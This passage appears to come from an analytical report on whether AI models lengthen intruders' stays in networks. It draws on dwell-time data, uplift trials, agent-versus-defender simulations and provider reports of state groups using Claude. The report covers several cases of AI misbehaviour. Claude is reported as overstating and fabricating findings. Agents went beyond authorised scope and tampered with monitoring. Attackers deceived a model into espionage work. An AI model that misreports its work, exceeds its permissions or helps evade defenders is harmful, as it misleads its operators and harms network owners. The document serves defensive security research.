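Mandiant's description of how long-staying groups avoid notice weakens Anthropic's argument that AI helps attackers by making detected tools easier to replace. According to Kutscher, such groups use little custom malware and rely on what is already present in the victim's systems. They therefore have few tools of their own to replace. The argument still applies to espionage groups that build their own tools, such as the group behind the BRICKSTORM backdoor. Kutscher had already described hackers linked to China as taking extra steps to stay longer in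 2024, and he credited their own engineering and choice of targets.

### How the median can fall when intruders are harder to find

An extortionist's stay ends when defenders detect him or when he reveals himself to demand payment, whichever comes first. If T is the time defenders would need to find him and R is the time until he reveals himself, the observed stay is min(T, R).

Suppose defenders would need 20 days to find an extortionist, but he finishes his work and announces himself after 10. Investigators record a dwell time of 10 days. Now suppose AI makes him twice as hard to find, so that defenders would need 40 days, and also lets him finish in 5. Investigators would then record a dwell time of 5 days, half the earlier figure, even though he could have stayed hidden for twice as long as before.

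In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Dwell time in those cases mostly measures how long the attacker chose to wait, and shows only that defenders would have needed at least that long to detect the intrusion themselves. Across all cases in which the attacker informed the victim, including those without ransomware, the median rose from five days to seven in 2025, so Mandiant's data show no sign that these attackers were waiting less time.

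Spies don't send ransom notes, so for them R is effectively infinite and the observed stay equals T. If AI doubled the time defenders needed to find spies, the espionage median would also double once defenders had found enough of them. The espionage median of 122 days is therefore much more relevant to persistence than the headline figure of 14 days, but one year's value can't show a trend.

### What the series can say about AI

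The figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI models had already let ordinary criminals in general stay several times as long by 2025. Ordinary crime supplies most of the cases near the middle of both companies' data, so the medians should have jumped. Sophos's median for all cases rose by a day and Mandiant's by three, and changes in the kinds of case could account for most of Mandiant's rise. This evidence is somewhat weakened by the speed of extortionists, because a criminal who could stay longer may prefer to finish early.

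Dwell-time figures provide almost no evidence on the narrower claim that AI helps espionage groups keep their access. These groups have the most to gain from a longer stay, but the length of their stays barely affects the overall median, and the most successful intrusions are missing from the data because they are still undetected. The 2025 median of 14 days is consistent with AI models adding nothing to espionage groups' stays or adding two months to each.

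The data are also old for this subject, since neither company's cases run past 2025. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* describes a later Sophos report on an intruder inside a customer's network who used about a dozen AI agents to write and test code for evading three security products. The work took days, where a human team would have needed several weeks. This is evidence of saved labour, not of a longer stay, but it means that Sophos's verdict on 2025 may not hold for 2026.

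Companies could make dwell-time figures more useful by publishing a separate median dwell time for espionage cases every year, grouping cases by the date of the break-in as well as the date of discovery, and recording any sign that the intruder used an AI model. Even then, comparing intrusions with and without signs of AI use would mislead if the groups that adopt AI first were already the best at hiding.

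## Trials of people with and without a model

Randomised trials can estimate the difference a model makes, whereas dwell-time figures do not show how an intruder would have fared without one. A trial with 157 people found that the chatbots of 2025 gave would-be hackers little help. A later trial with 40 people, half of whom worked with an agent, found a large benefit. Nobody in either trial was trying to catch the intruders, so the results are only indirect evidence about how long attackers can stay inside a defended network.

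### Little help from the chatbots of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute wanted to know how much models help attackers who are not experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND tested novices and people with more technical skill. Half of the participants had no AI tools, and the other half could use OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models at the time. Everyone worked on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden token. The challenges formed three attack chains and covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and using software flaws.

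Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. AI helped novices most on the opening questions, so their gains are weak evidence about intruders who are already inside a network. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference in speed was statistically significant, nor were most of the differences in completion.

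The speed figures cover only the people who finished. If AI helps some weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have failed, those people are probably slow and lower the AI group's average speed. The gain in speed for any one person could then be larger than the measured gain.

The models' safeguards blocked at least one request from half of the participants with AI. Of those people, 40%, or a fifth of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. An attacker using an equally capable model with weaker safeguards might therefore have gained more than these participants did.

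### What "not significant" means with 157 people

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a difference falls short of that standard, the trial has not ruled out chance, but it has not shown that AI had no effect either.

To illustrate the uncertainty with invented numbers, suppose that 40 novices in each group attempted the easiest chain, and that 12 finished without AI and 19 with it. The completion rates would be 30% and 47.5%, close to the 18-point gap that RAND found. If AI made no difference, a gap of at least seven people in either direction would still occur in about one trial in seven. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 4 percentage points worse with AI to 39 points better. The result would therefore be compatible with AI having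 no effect, and also with AI more than doubling the number of novices who succeed.

On the same assumptions, a trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points. RAND's trial had 157 participants of all skill levels. The 13-point difference between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates. Aguirre and colleagues therefore report only "limited evidence" that novices gained more.

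The lack of a significant difference is more informative on the harder chains. If all 78 or so people with AI had attempted a chain and none had completed it, the true completion rate for people like them would very probably be below 4%. A few did succeed, so the limit is somewhat higher, but AI cannot have raised the completion rate much, because it stayed close to zero. AI may still have helped people get further before they failed, which a count of completed chains would not show.

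### What the control group could look up

In their summary of the trial, Aguirre and colleagues describe "control groups without AI access" but do not say whether those groups could search the web. If they could, the trial measured what a model adds to attack knowledge that anyone can find. If not, some of the measured benefit may have come from models passing on that knowledge, in which case the benefit beyond it would be even smaller than the measured one.

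The finding that 2025 chatbots gave people at this skill level little uplift therefore holds either way, unless AI-written search results gave the control group much of the same help.

Other researchers explicitly compared models with public sources. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, included a June 2023 experiment in which participants played cyber war games with either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), researchers at Meta had people attempt one attack with the open internet but no model, and then a different attack with a model. They found no significant difference in how readily people completed the phases of an attack. The p-value was 0.34 for novices, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. It was 0.75 for experts,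 who completed 6% fewer phases with the model.

Meta's design was weaker than RAND's because everyone used the model second and on a new challenge. Practice, tiredness or a difference in difficulty could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. The researchers warned that they could not draw sound conclusions about what caused the differences they saw. Still, the two studies used different designs and different generations of chatbot, and neither found a clear benefit. This somewhat supports the view that models, as advisers, had added little to public tradecraft by 2025.

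### The same challenges, given to agents

That support weakened within months, when Sperisen and colleagues re-tested RAND's challenges with AI agents, which solved each one in under an hour. The researchers used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

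The re-test supersedes the trial as evidence of what models can do. By April 2026, a publicly available product could complete the harder chains almost unaided, although at the beginning of the year it was reasonable to think that a novice with a leading model could not complete them. Models have improved further since then. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the most difficult cyber range that the UK institute had built.

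RAND recruited no novices for the re-test, however, and assigned nobody to work with or without an agent. The researchers infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is plausible, given how little they contributed themselves, and it would imply a very large uplift, since people without AI almost never finished the harder chains. But a novice might give up when the agent stalls, or fail to recognise that it has gone wrong, and the researchers concede that some people would find even the installation daunting. The researchers also knew in advance that every challenge had a solution, whereas an attacker facing an unfamiliar network would not know whether one exists.

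In one incident in the re-test, an agent saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that if an organisation clears up an intrusion incompletely, later agents may exploit what remains. Access left behind by one intruder could then be useful to another long after the first has gone. Nobody was trying to clear up the target in the exercise, so the incident doesn't show how long such access would survive in a defended network.

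*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) partly answers whether the agents did better because the models were newer or because their role had changed. The researchers studied 41 of the 95 contestants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. These 41 could use a chat assistant that offered several models. Alongside the contest, the researchers ran four agent programs, each with three Claude models, on the same challenges. The best of these 12 combinations scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96.

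Tang and colleagues concluded from 2,299 chat messages that the people were often the bottleneck, because they wrote poor prompts and left out details the model needed. An agent runs its own tools, sees the results and prompts itself. This suggests that much of the gap between RAND's trial and its re-test came from the change of role. The evidence is not conclusive, because taking the best of 12 combinations favours the agents, and most of the contestants were undergraduates, 17 of whom had never entered such a contest. The study also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the chat assistant helped.

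### People working with an agent

Unlike RAND's re-test, the trial in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people. They did penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 people by their experience of this work, then randomly chose one member of each pair who could use an agent, Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each person spent eight hours on a separate copy of a simulated network, which had one section exposed to the outside and several internal sections behind it.

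All 40 participants gained a foothold in the exposed section. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent then found weaknesses in internal systems, compared with three of the 20 without it. The researchers also ran the agent alone for the same length of time. It reported 22 valid findings, more than the average person in either group, but it never got into the internal network.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 65% and 15%, even with only 20 people in each group. A rough 95% interval for the gain is 24 to 76 percentage points. RAND's trial would very probably have detected a 50-point gain, so its participants probably did not get one that large.

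Intruders who stay a long time usually need lateral movement, which here meant getting from the exposed section to the internal one. Users had to steer the agent there. They intervened 1,131 times, and the largest share, 31%, came after the first break-in, while they were extending their access. One participant stopped when the agent reported that no opportunities were left. Another got the same report, told the agent to search more widely, and reached the internal systems. This reliance on human steering may not last, because the researchers tested only one modest model in one environment, and stronger agents have since completed long attacks on their own.

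The trial also produced two findings that might matter for concealment, although Yu and colleagues did not measure it. They had told participants which systems they were allowed to test. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent went outside those limits, compared with two of the 20 without it. The group with the agent took 505 forbidden actions, 87% of them by four people, and the group without it took 8. Criminals have no such limits, but an agent that touches systems a spy did not mean to touch gives defenders more chances to notice him.

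Twelve of the 13 agent users who reached the internal network got in through the same weak point, while two people without the agent used a route that no agent user managed. If many attackers rely on the same model, their intrusions may become more alike, which would make them easier to anticipate. This is speculative, because the evidence comes from one model and one network, which has a limited number of ways in.

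### Who gains most

The intruders who stay longest are mostly skilled espionage groups, so it matters whether models help experts as well as beginners. The best evidence on this comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to understand hostile software. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study presented in 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues gave 24 experts and 24 novices two challenges each. Each person had a model's help on one of the two, chosen at random, and a web browser on both. This let the study compare each person's work with and without a model, though on different programs.

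With the model, novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, matching that of the experts. Experts gained little overall, and the model's false statements sometimes harmed their work, especially when they were looking for vulnerabilities. Both groups could save time on routine material, recognising standard algorithms up to 2.4 times faster.

If the same holds for intrusion, models would increase the number of capable intruders more than they would improve the best ones. An espionage group might save some labour but stay no longer than before. But this is weak evidence about intrusion, because participants read code without running it and had no network to hide in. The researchers also recruited them in 2024 and 2025, when models mostly worked as assistants. Agents can now take over whole tasks, so the gains for experts may no longer be small.

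A much larger contest shows the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran the 72-hour NeuroGrid contest in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, counting only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

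The figure of 3.2 depends partly on how Hack The Box averaged its results. It divided the AI teams' success rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. If 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 4% and 1% solve a hard one, the ratios are 2 and 4. Their average is 3, although the AI teams' combined success rate is only about 2.1 times as high. Hard challenges that very few teams solve can therefore strongly affect the average. If the company ranked the two groups separately, the ratio for the top 5% is also based on just six AI teams.

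The bigger problem is that teams decided for themselves whether to use AI. Nobody assigned similar teams to work with and without agents, although Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind. More than half of the human teams solved nothing, and many may have entered casually, whereas entering an agent takes some effort. Strong teams may also be the first to adopt agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's next contest, in 2026, and adds that "being near the top is not the same as causing it".

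In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), the fifth-placed entrant in NeuroGrid, described an AI agent that solved its challenges with no manual work. 0ca only started the agent and encouraged it when it gave up. Comparing this AI team with a human team does not measure uplift, because it tests an agent against people rather than people with AI help against people without it.

Even the effect on speed is unclear. Hack The Box puts AI teams 43% ahead among all teams that solved at least one challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average, and IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human ones. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that employers should train their staff to work with AI. The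 contest is good evidence that agents could already solve many professional-grade challenges in late 2025, but it doesn't reliably measure how much they improved any given team.

### Nobody scored staying undetected

All of these studies rewarded participants for solving, finding or understanding something. None scored how long they remained undetected.

| Study | Time allowed or used | What the researchers scored |
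|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Eight hours | Completed attack chains and speed |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Under an hour per challenge | Solved challenges and cost |
| Tang and colleagues | 24 hours | Contest points |
| Yu and colleagues | Eight hours | Weaknesses found, systems reached, forbidden actions |
| Basque and colleagues | About two and a quarter hours per person | Understanding of two programs |
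| Hack The Box | 72 hours | Solved challenges and speed |

The longest of these exercises lasted three days, while the median espionage case in Mandiant's 2025 data lasted 122 days. Longer exercises would still not have tested whether participants could stay undetected, because nobody is watching in a capture-the-flag challenge and only finding the token counts. A participant can fail 49 times out of 50 without penalty, whereas each failed attempt on a monitored network may raise an alarm. NeuroGrid did have a forensics category, but forensics challenges usually test how well people read traces, as an investigator would, so the results are weak evidence of how well an intruder could remove them.

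An intruder could score well in such an exercise but have a shorter stay. Suppose that each action he takes has a 0.5% chance of alerting the defenders, and that one alert ends the intrusion. At five actions a day, he lasts about 40 days on average. If an agent lets him take 50 actions a day, each just as noticeable as before, he lasts between four and five days, but his speed would earn him a higher score in a capture-the-flag contest. If a model instead halved the chance of an alert from each action and he continued at five a day, he would last about 80 days, but his contest score would not change.

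The trials do bear on what an intruder must be able to do before a long stay is possible. In Yu and colleagues' trial, far more people reached the internal network, where spies usually want to be, with an agent's help than without it. This makes it more credible that models increase the number of people who could attempt a long stay. The savings in time and money, clearest in RAND's re-test, make it credible that a long stay could need less labour. Neither finding is evidence that models lengthen or shorten the stay of an intruder who could already get in unaided.

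A trial to test whether a model helps attackers stay longer would have to give people with and without one the same initial access and have defenders work against both groups. Sperisen and colleagues call for active defenders in future tests, but expect such tests to be much more complex and expensive, and their results to depend on the defenders' skill.

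## Tests of AI agents against active defenders

In 2026, researchers began testing AI agents in simulated networks where another agent tried to catch them. The defenders noticed most of the attackers within an hour but often failed to remove them, and they missed a few. No session with a defender lasted much more than twelve hours, so the tests are better evidence of how agents behave on a monitored network than of how long they could stay there.

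### Why a network without defenders is a poor test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step cyber range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, built around industrial systems, in 3 of 10.

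Both ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, which is when staying inside becomes a problem for an intruder. But AISI calls these networks "small, undefended". They have no defensive tools, nobody monitors them, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. AISI repeated this caveat when it compared freely downloadable models with the leading ones.

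Without active defenders, a failed attempt also has no consequences. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its attempts will get through after three or four tries on average if it can keep trying. If defenders notice the first failure and close the way in, its chance of getting through is only 30%. AISI also found that models got further with a larger computing budget, up to the highest budget it tested. On a monitored network, the extra activity would give defenders more to notice.

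AISI has since built a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models beat it in every completed run, after the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The result is strong evidence that agents can now get through better-protected networks, but not that they can do so unnoticed, because an agent can defeat a security control and still set off alarms.

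### Quick to recover, but noisy

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds some defences. Its eight simulated company networks contain 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys that lead nowhere. Some of the networks have security software that blocks hostile files, and some have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity. In one network, certain machines restart from time to time, so an attacker has to keep a way back in. This tests persistence in the technical sense, but each task lasts at most two hours, and the score counts compromised machines rather than how long the agent kept its access.

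The researchers tested six combinations of model and agent software. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks that follow a break-in. The others averaged between 6% and 15%. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness to exploit, and each visit gave defenders another chance to notice them.

Two of the findings bear on Anthropic's argument that AI has made it easier for attackers to recover from detection. First, when antivirus software removed a hostile file, agents could alter the file and quickly regain their foothold. Liu and colleagues conclude that blocking known files is often not enough to stop an agent. This supports the premise that models can easily replace a detected tool. Second, the same agents repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs, so a security team that reads those warnings could still cut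 off their access.

### How much defending agents helped

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measure of a defender's effect. The researchers ran the same attacking agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where most of the researchers work. On two of the four networks, which simulate a company and a military exercise, the defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack began.

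| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | 6 of 6 targets | None | None |
| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 targets | None | None |
| Simulated company | 11 machines in 4h 11m | 6 machines in 12h 9m | 11 machines in 4h 45m |
| Simulated military exercise | 16 machines in about 48h, over several sessions | None in 6h 53m | None in 4h 39m |

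For the networks of 6 and 30 machines, the table shows the best deployments, in which defenders controlled every machine. A single defender on one machine was much less effective. The attacker still took four of the six targets on the 6-machine network and between 18 and 21 on the 30-machine network, where it had taken 20 with no defender present.

The perfect scores overstate how well the defenders did. On the 30-machine network, the defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable, which at a real company would also lock out customers and staff. The exercise didn't penalise defenders for disrupting the network. AISI's ranges have the opposite bias, favouring attackers because they don't penalise them for setting off alerts.

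The researchers summarise their results by saying that defenders cut attackers' success to between zero and 55% of its undefended level. The upper figure comes from the company network, where the attacker took six machines when Opus 4.6 defended it and eleven when nothing did. The range leaves out most of the deployments with a single defender, as well as the session with the smaller defending model, which made no difference to the number of machines lost. The comparison between six machines and eleven is also fragile, because the eleven come from the attacker's more successful of two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker took only six, partly because some machines crashed. Two runs under the same conditions therefore differed by as much as the effect that the researchers attribute to the defender.

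The company network session that lasted just over twelve hours is the most interesting for persistence. The defender first detected the attacker after about two hours and blocked its address, but about ten hours later the attacker gained control of the network's central accounts. Dwell time is usually counted only until detection, so it was about two hours here, although the attacker kept working for several times as long. When the smaller model was the defender, it detected its attacker after about 20 minutes, but in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine and could no longer defend anything.

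The company and military networks also contained malware that the exercise designers had planted to represent an earlier intrusion. This tested whether the defenders could find an intruder who had arrived before them, as is usual in a long stay. Opus 4.6 found and removed the malware on the military network but not on the company network, where the smaller model did remove it. Planted files are easier to find and remove than a live intruder who can react. Even so, a defender's success at stopping a new attack did not reliably predict whether it would find an old one.

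### How soon the defenders noticed

A later study by the same group, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), measured detection on the company and military networks in 20 sessions of about six hours each. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker, this time with instructions to imitate one of five known state groups. The defenders used the same two models as before and again had a 30-minute head start.

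| Network and defender | Time to first detection | Never detected | No usable time | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | 21 minutes to 2 hours (4 sessions) | 1 | 0 | 2 to 8 |
| Company, alias2-mini | 8 minutes to 2 hours (3 sessions) | 2 | 0 | 6 to 12 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 10 to 90 minutes (5 sessions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military, alias2-mini | 16 minutes (1 session) | 1 | 3 | 0 to 2 |

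The researchers write that defenders never detected the attacker in three sessions, but their table lists four. Treating those four as longer than any recorded time gives a median time to detection of 35 minutes across the 17 usable sessions. The agents' network scanning and many failed logins usually triggered detection.

By this measure the agents were conspicuous. Balassone and colleagues report seeing none of the usual methods of evasion or anti-forensics, although several of the groups the agents were imitating are known for them. This is slightly overstated, because their own list of observed behaviour includes tampering with monitoring software in at least two sessions, which most analysts would call evasion. In eight of the ten sessions on the company network, some of the attackers' activity also passed for ordinary administration. The agents sometimes escaped notice, but they showed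 little sign of the patient concealment that long espionage operations depend on.

Detection poorly predicted how much the attacker compromised. The defender that noticed its attacker fastest, after eight minutes, still lost all twelve machines. In one session on the military network, the defender never noticed the attacker, but the attacker compromised nothing. The defenders' preparation before the attack, above all replacing preset passwords, mattered more than how quickly they reacted.

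The undetected sessions are the best support in these tests for the view that models help intruders stay, but they also partly reflect how well the defenders performed. As the defender, Opus 4.6 missed the attacker in one of ten sessions, and the smaller model missed it in three of the seven sessions with a usable record, though with so few sessions chance could explain the difference. The attacking model was the same throughout, so an attacker that went unnoticed had not necessarily hidden better than one that the defender caught.

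### What the division between the networks proves

All ten sessions on the company network ended in what Balassone and colleagues class as a compromise, while all ten on the military network ended in a stalemate or with the defenders holding out. The company network is loosely divided, so an intruder who gets in can move through much of it, whereas the military network has strict internal barriers. The researchers conclude that the network's structure decided the outcome, regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which model defended.

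The split is slightly less clear than it seems, because the researchers scored two similar sessions differently. Their rule counted a network as compromised only if the attacker gained control of the central accounts or at least three machines. In one session on the company network, the attacker took two machines and got no further, but the researchers counted this as a win for the attacker. In one session on the military network, the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers counted this as a successful defence.

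A more serious problem is that the sessions, at about five and a half hours, were probably too short for an attacker to conquer the military network even if nobody had defended it. In the group's earlier tests, an unopposed attacker needed about four hours to conquer the company network and about 48 to conquer the military one. Its first session on the military network lasted a little over four hours, and it took three machines. The defenders may explain why the attacker usually took no machines instead of three, but most of the contrast between the two networks was already present in the tests without defenders.

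The tests also covered only two networks, which differed in more than their internal barriers. The military network had stronger passwords, for example. Ten sessions on one network are good evidence about that network, but they are not ten separate tests of strict division. The conclusion is still plausible, since an intruder who cannot reach other machines has less to gain from staying, but it needs testing on networks that differ only in their internal barriers.

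Seven of the eleven researchers behind *Synthetic APTs* work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. The researchers declare no competing interests. Their commercial interest is clearest in the claim that alias2-mini achieved the same "strategic" results as Opus 4.6, although it lost an average of 9.8 machines on the company network, compared with 4.6 for Opus 4.6. The basic counts are easier to trust because the researchers published these figures and reported that alias2-mini missed detections and repeatedly locked itself out. The detection times are somewhat less certain because a language model drafted the account of each session from the logs before a person checked it.

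### A test on a working cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on a system closer to a live one. AISI's own engineers spent two weeks using several leading models to attack a separate copy of the institute's research platform. The copy held no real data, but its detection systems were identical to the original's. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

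The most capable models combined several flaws, moved between parts of the system and reached other users' data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150 in usage costs. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. The institute's more advanced monitoring scans the cloud environment and has sensors on individual machines. It correctly flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous, such as repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected traffic leaving the test environment.

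This complicates the claim that agents are noisy. Their activity was aggressive enough for one system to detect, but another system on the same platform missed it. An organisation relying on the basic product would have had no alert to investigate. In *Synthetic APTs*, by contrast, the defender was an agent that looked for an attack throughout the session. Many real organisations probably have something closer to the basic product, so the median of 35 minutes may be far too short for them.

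The exercise is limited evidence about intruders. The agents began with a legitimate user's access, so much of what they did would have looked normal at first. An outsider would have had to obtain that access without raising suspicion. AISI reports that the better monitoring caught "some" of the aggressive behaviour but doesn't give a proportion. The engineers were looking for flaws to fix and did not measure how long an agent could keep its access after the monitoring flagged it, so it is unclear whether a single alert would have ended the intrusion or gone unread.

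### From hours to months

The results of *Synthetic APTs* cannot be extrapolated to the length of real espionage cases. About a quarter of the attackers in the usable sessions went unnoticed for roughly five and a half hours. If the risk of detection stayed constant, fewer than one in 400 would last a full day and practically none would last a week, yet Mandiant's median espionage case in 2025 lasted nearly 500 times as long as a session.

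Real spies stay inside networks for months, so their risk of detection cannot be constant. It is probably highest while they explore the network and much lower once they have found what they want and mostly wait. The tests cover the early, riskier stage and leave out the waiting that makes up most of a long stay. An agent that is bad at the early stage may never reach the later one. But an espionage group could have its own experts do the early work and use a model only later, and none of these tests measure how well that would work.

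The defenders also had an advantage over real ones, because they were in place before the attacker arrived and had nothing to do except look for it. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the case in which the attacker is already inside when the defence begins. The people who eventually find long intrusions are usually in that position.

None of the tests had human attackers face the same defenders, so they cannot measure uplift. Opus 4.6 might have been noisier than a competent human intruder or quieter than a careless one. Sperisen and colleagues called for tests with active defenders, but the tests so far cover only agents working alone.

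Opus 4.6 is also no longer a leading model. On AISI's 32-step range it completed an average of 16 steps, against 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview, and newer models have since beaten much harder targets. One of them might end the military network's perfect record. Defenders can use newer models too, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect improvements on the two sides to offset each other. But in their own tests on the company network, the attacker won whichever model was defending, which gives some reason to doubt this.

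More capable AI attackers are not necessarily quieter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the NCSC's observation in March 2026 that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The agency's officials still described AI-driven attacks as noisy that autumn, after several more capable models had come out. These reports are the best available sign that the noise in the simulations is not specific to Opus 4.6. They are weaker evidence about the quietest attackers, because the agency can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed.

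## What providers report about state actors

Unlike researchers who run trials and simulations, AI providers can sometimes watch a real espionage group at work. Since late 2025, providers have reported that state actors use models to keep access to accounts and avoid detection. But Anthropic, whose published cases are among the most detailed, does not say how long any victim stayed compromised.

### From research help to running operations

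In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut off the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for research, translation and routine programming. A few requests concerned avoiding security software, so state actors' interest in evasion was already present in the earliest reports. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, gave attackers only limited help with hacking beyond what they could already do with public tools. In October 2025, it still described attackers as adding AI to old methods to work faster, not as gaining new capabilities from its models.

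Two reports in November 2025 described more serious uses of AI. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a regular review by the company's Threat Intelligence Group, reported that attackers no longer used AI only to be more productive and had begun to deploy new kinds of AI-enabled malware "in active operations". About a week later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation in which Claude had done most of the hands-on work.

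The main change was that the model went from advising attackers to running tools for them. OpenAI's comparison with public tools leaves out much of this help, because it doesn't count the labour attackers save when the model runs those same tools.

### GTG-1002: a campaign run mostly by a model

Anthropic labels groups that abuse its models with the letters GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and a number. It detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, identified it with "high confidence" as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

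Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the group got into about one target in six. The true number may be higher, because Anthropic counted only the intrusions it could validate. It does not say how many of the other attempts had failed and how many were unfinished when it closed the accounts.

According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, and people supplied the other 10 to 20% of the effort. People chose the targets and approved the most consequential steps, such as moving from exploration to attack and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. If the shortest times go together and the longest times go together, the human share of the time was about 4%, so the estimate of 10 to 20% probably reflects more than hours worked. Anthropic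 based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but gives no formula. The estimate is a rough measure of saved labour and doesn't show how long the group stayed in any network.

Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check all its findings, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors could also shorten a stay on a monitored network, because trying a false credential produces a failed login, and failed logins were among the signs that led to agents being detected in Balassone and colleagues' simulations. Anthropic does not report whether this happened to GTG-1002, and newer models may make fewer errors.

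The report gives two hints about how long the attackers stayed, but no figure. Claude kept its working context across sessions over several days, so the operators could resume an operation without reconstructing earlier work. Anthropic also found evidence that the group handed its continuing access to other teams "for sustained operations" after collecting what it wanted in the first campaign. If so, the longest part of any stay came after Claude's involvement ended, and Anthropic could not observe it. Those teams may have used another model or none.

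Anthropic's response makes it even harder to judge how long the attackers could have stayed. Over ten days, the company banned the accounts it had identified and notified affected organisations. Any victim that acted on the warning cut the intrusion short, so nobody can say how long it would otherwise have lasted.

The case partly supports the view that models add little to publicly known attack methods. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, and its custom software mainly connected them to Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, three Anthropic researchers, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), gave the group's activity a risk score of 100 out of 100, although it used about as many different techniques as dozens of attackers with medium scores. They attributed the difference to how the group had organised its agents. The case suggests that a model can help an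 attacker considerably without teaching him new methods.

### GTG-20006: help with keeping access

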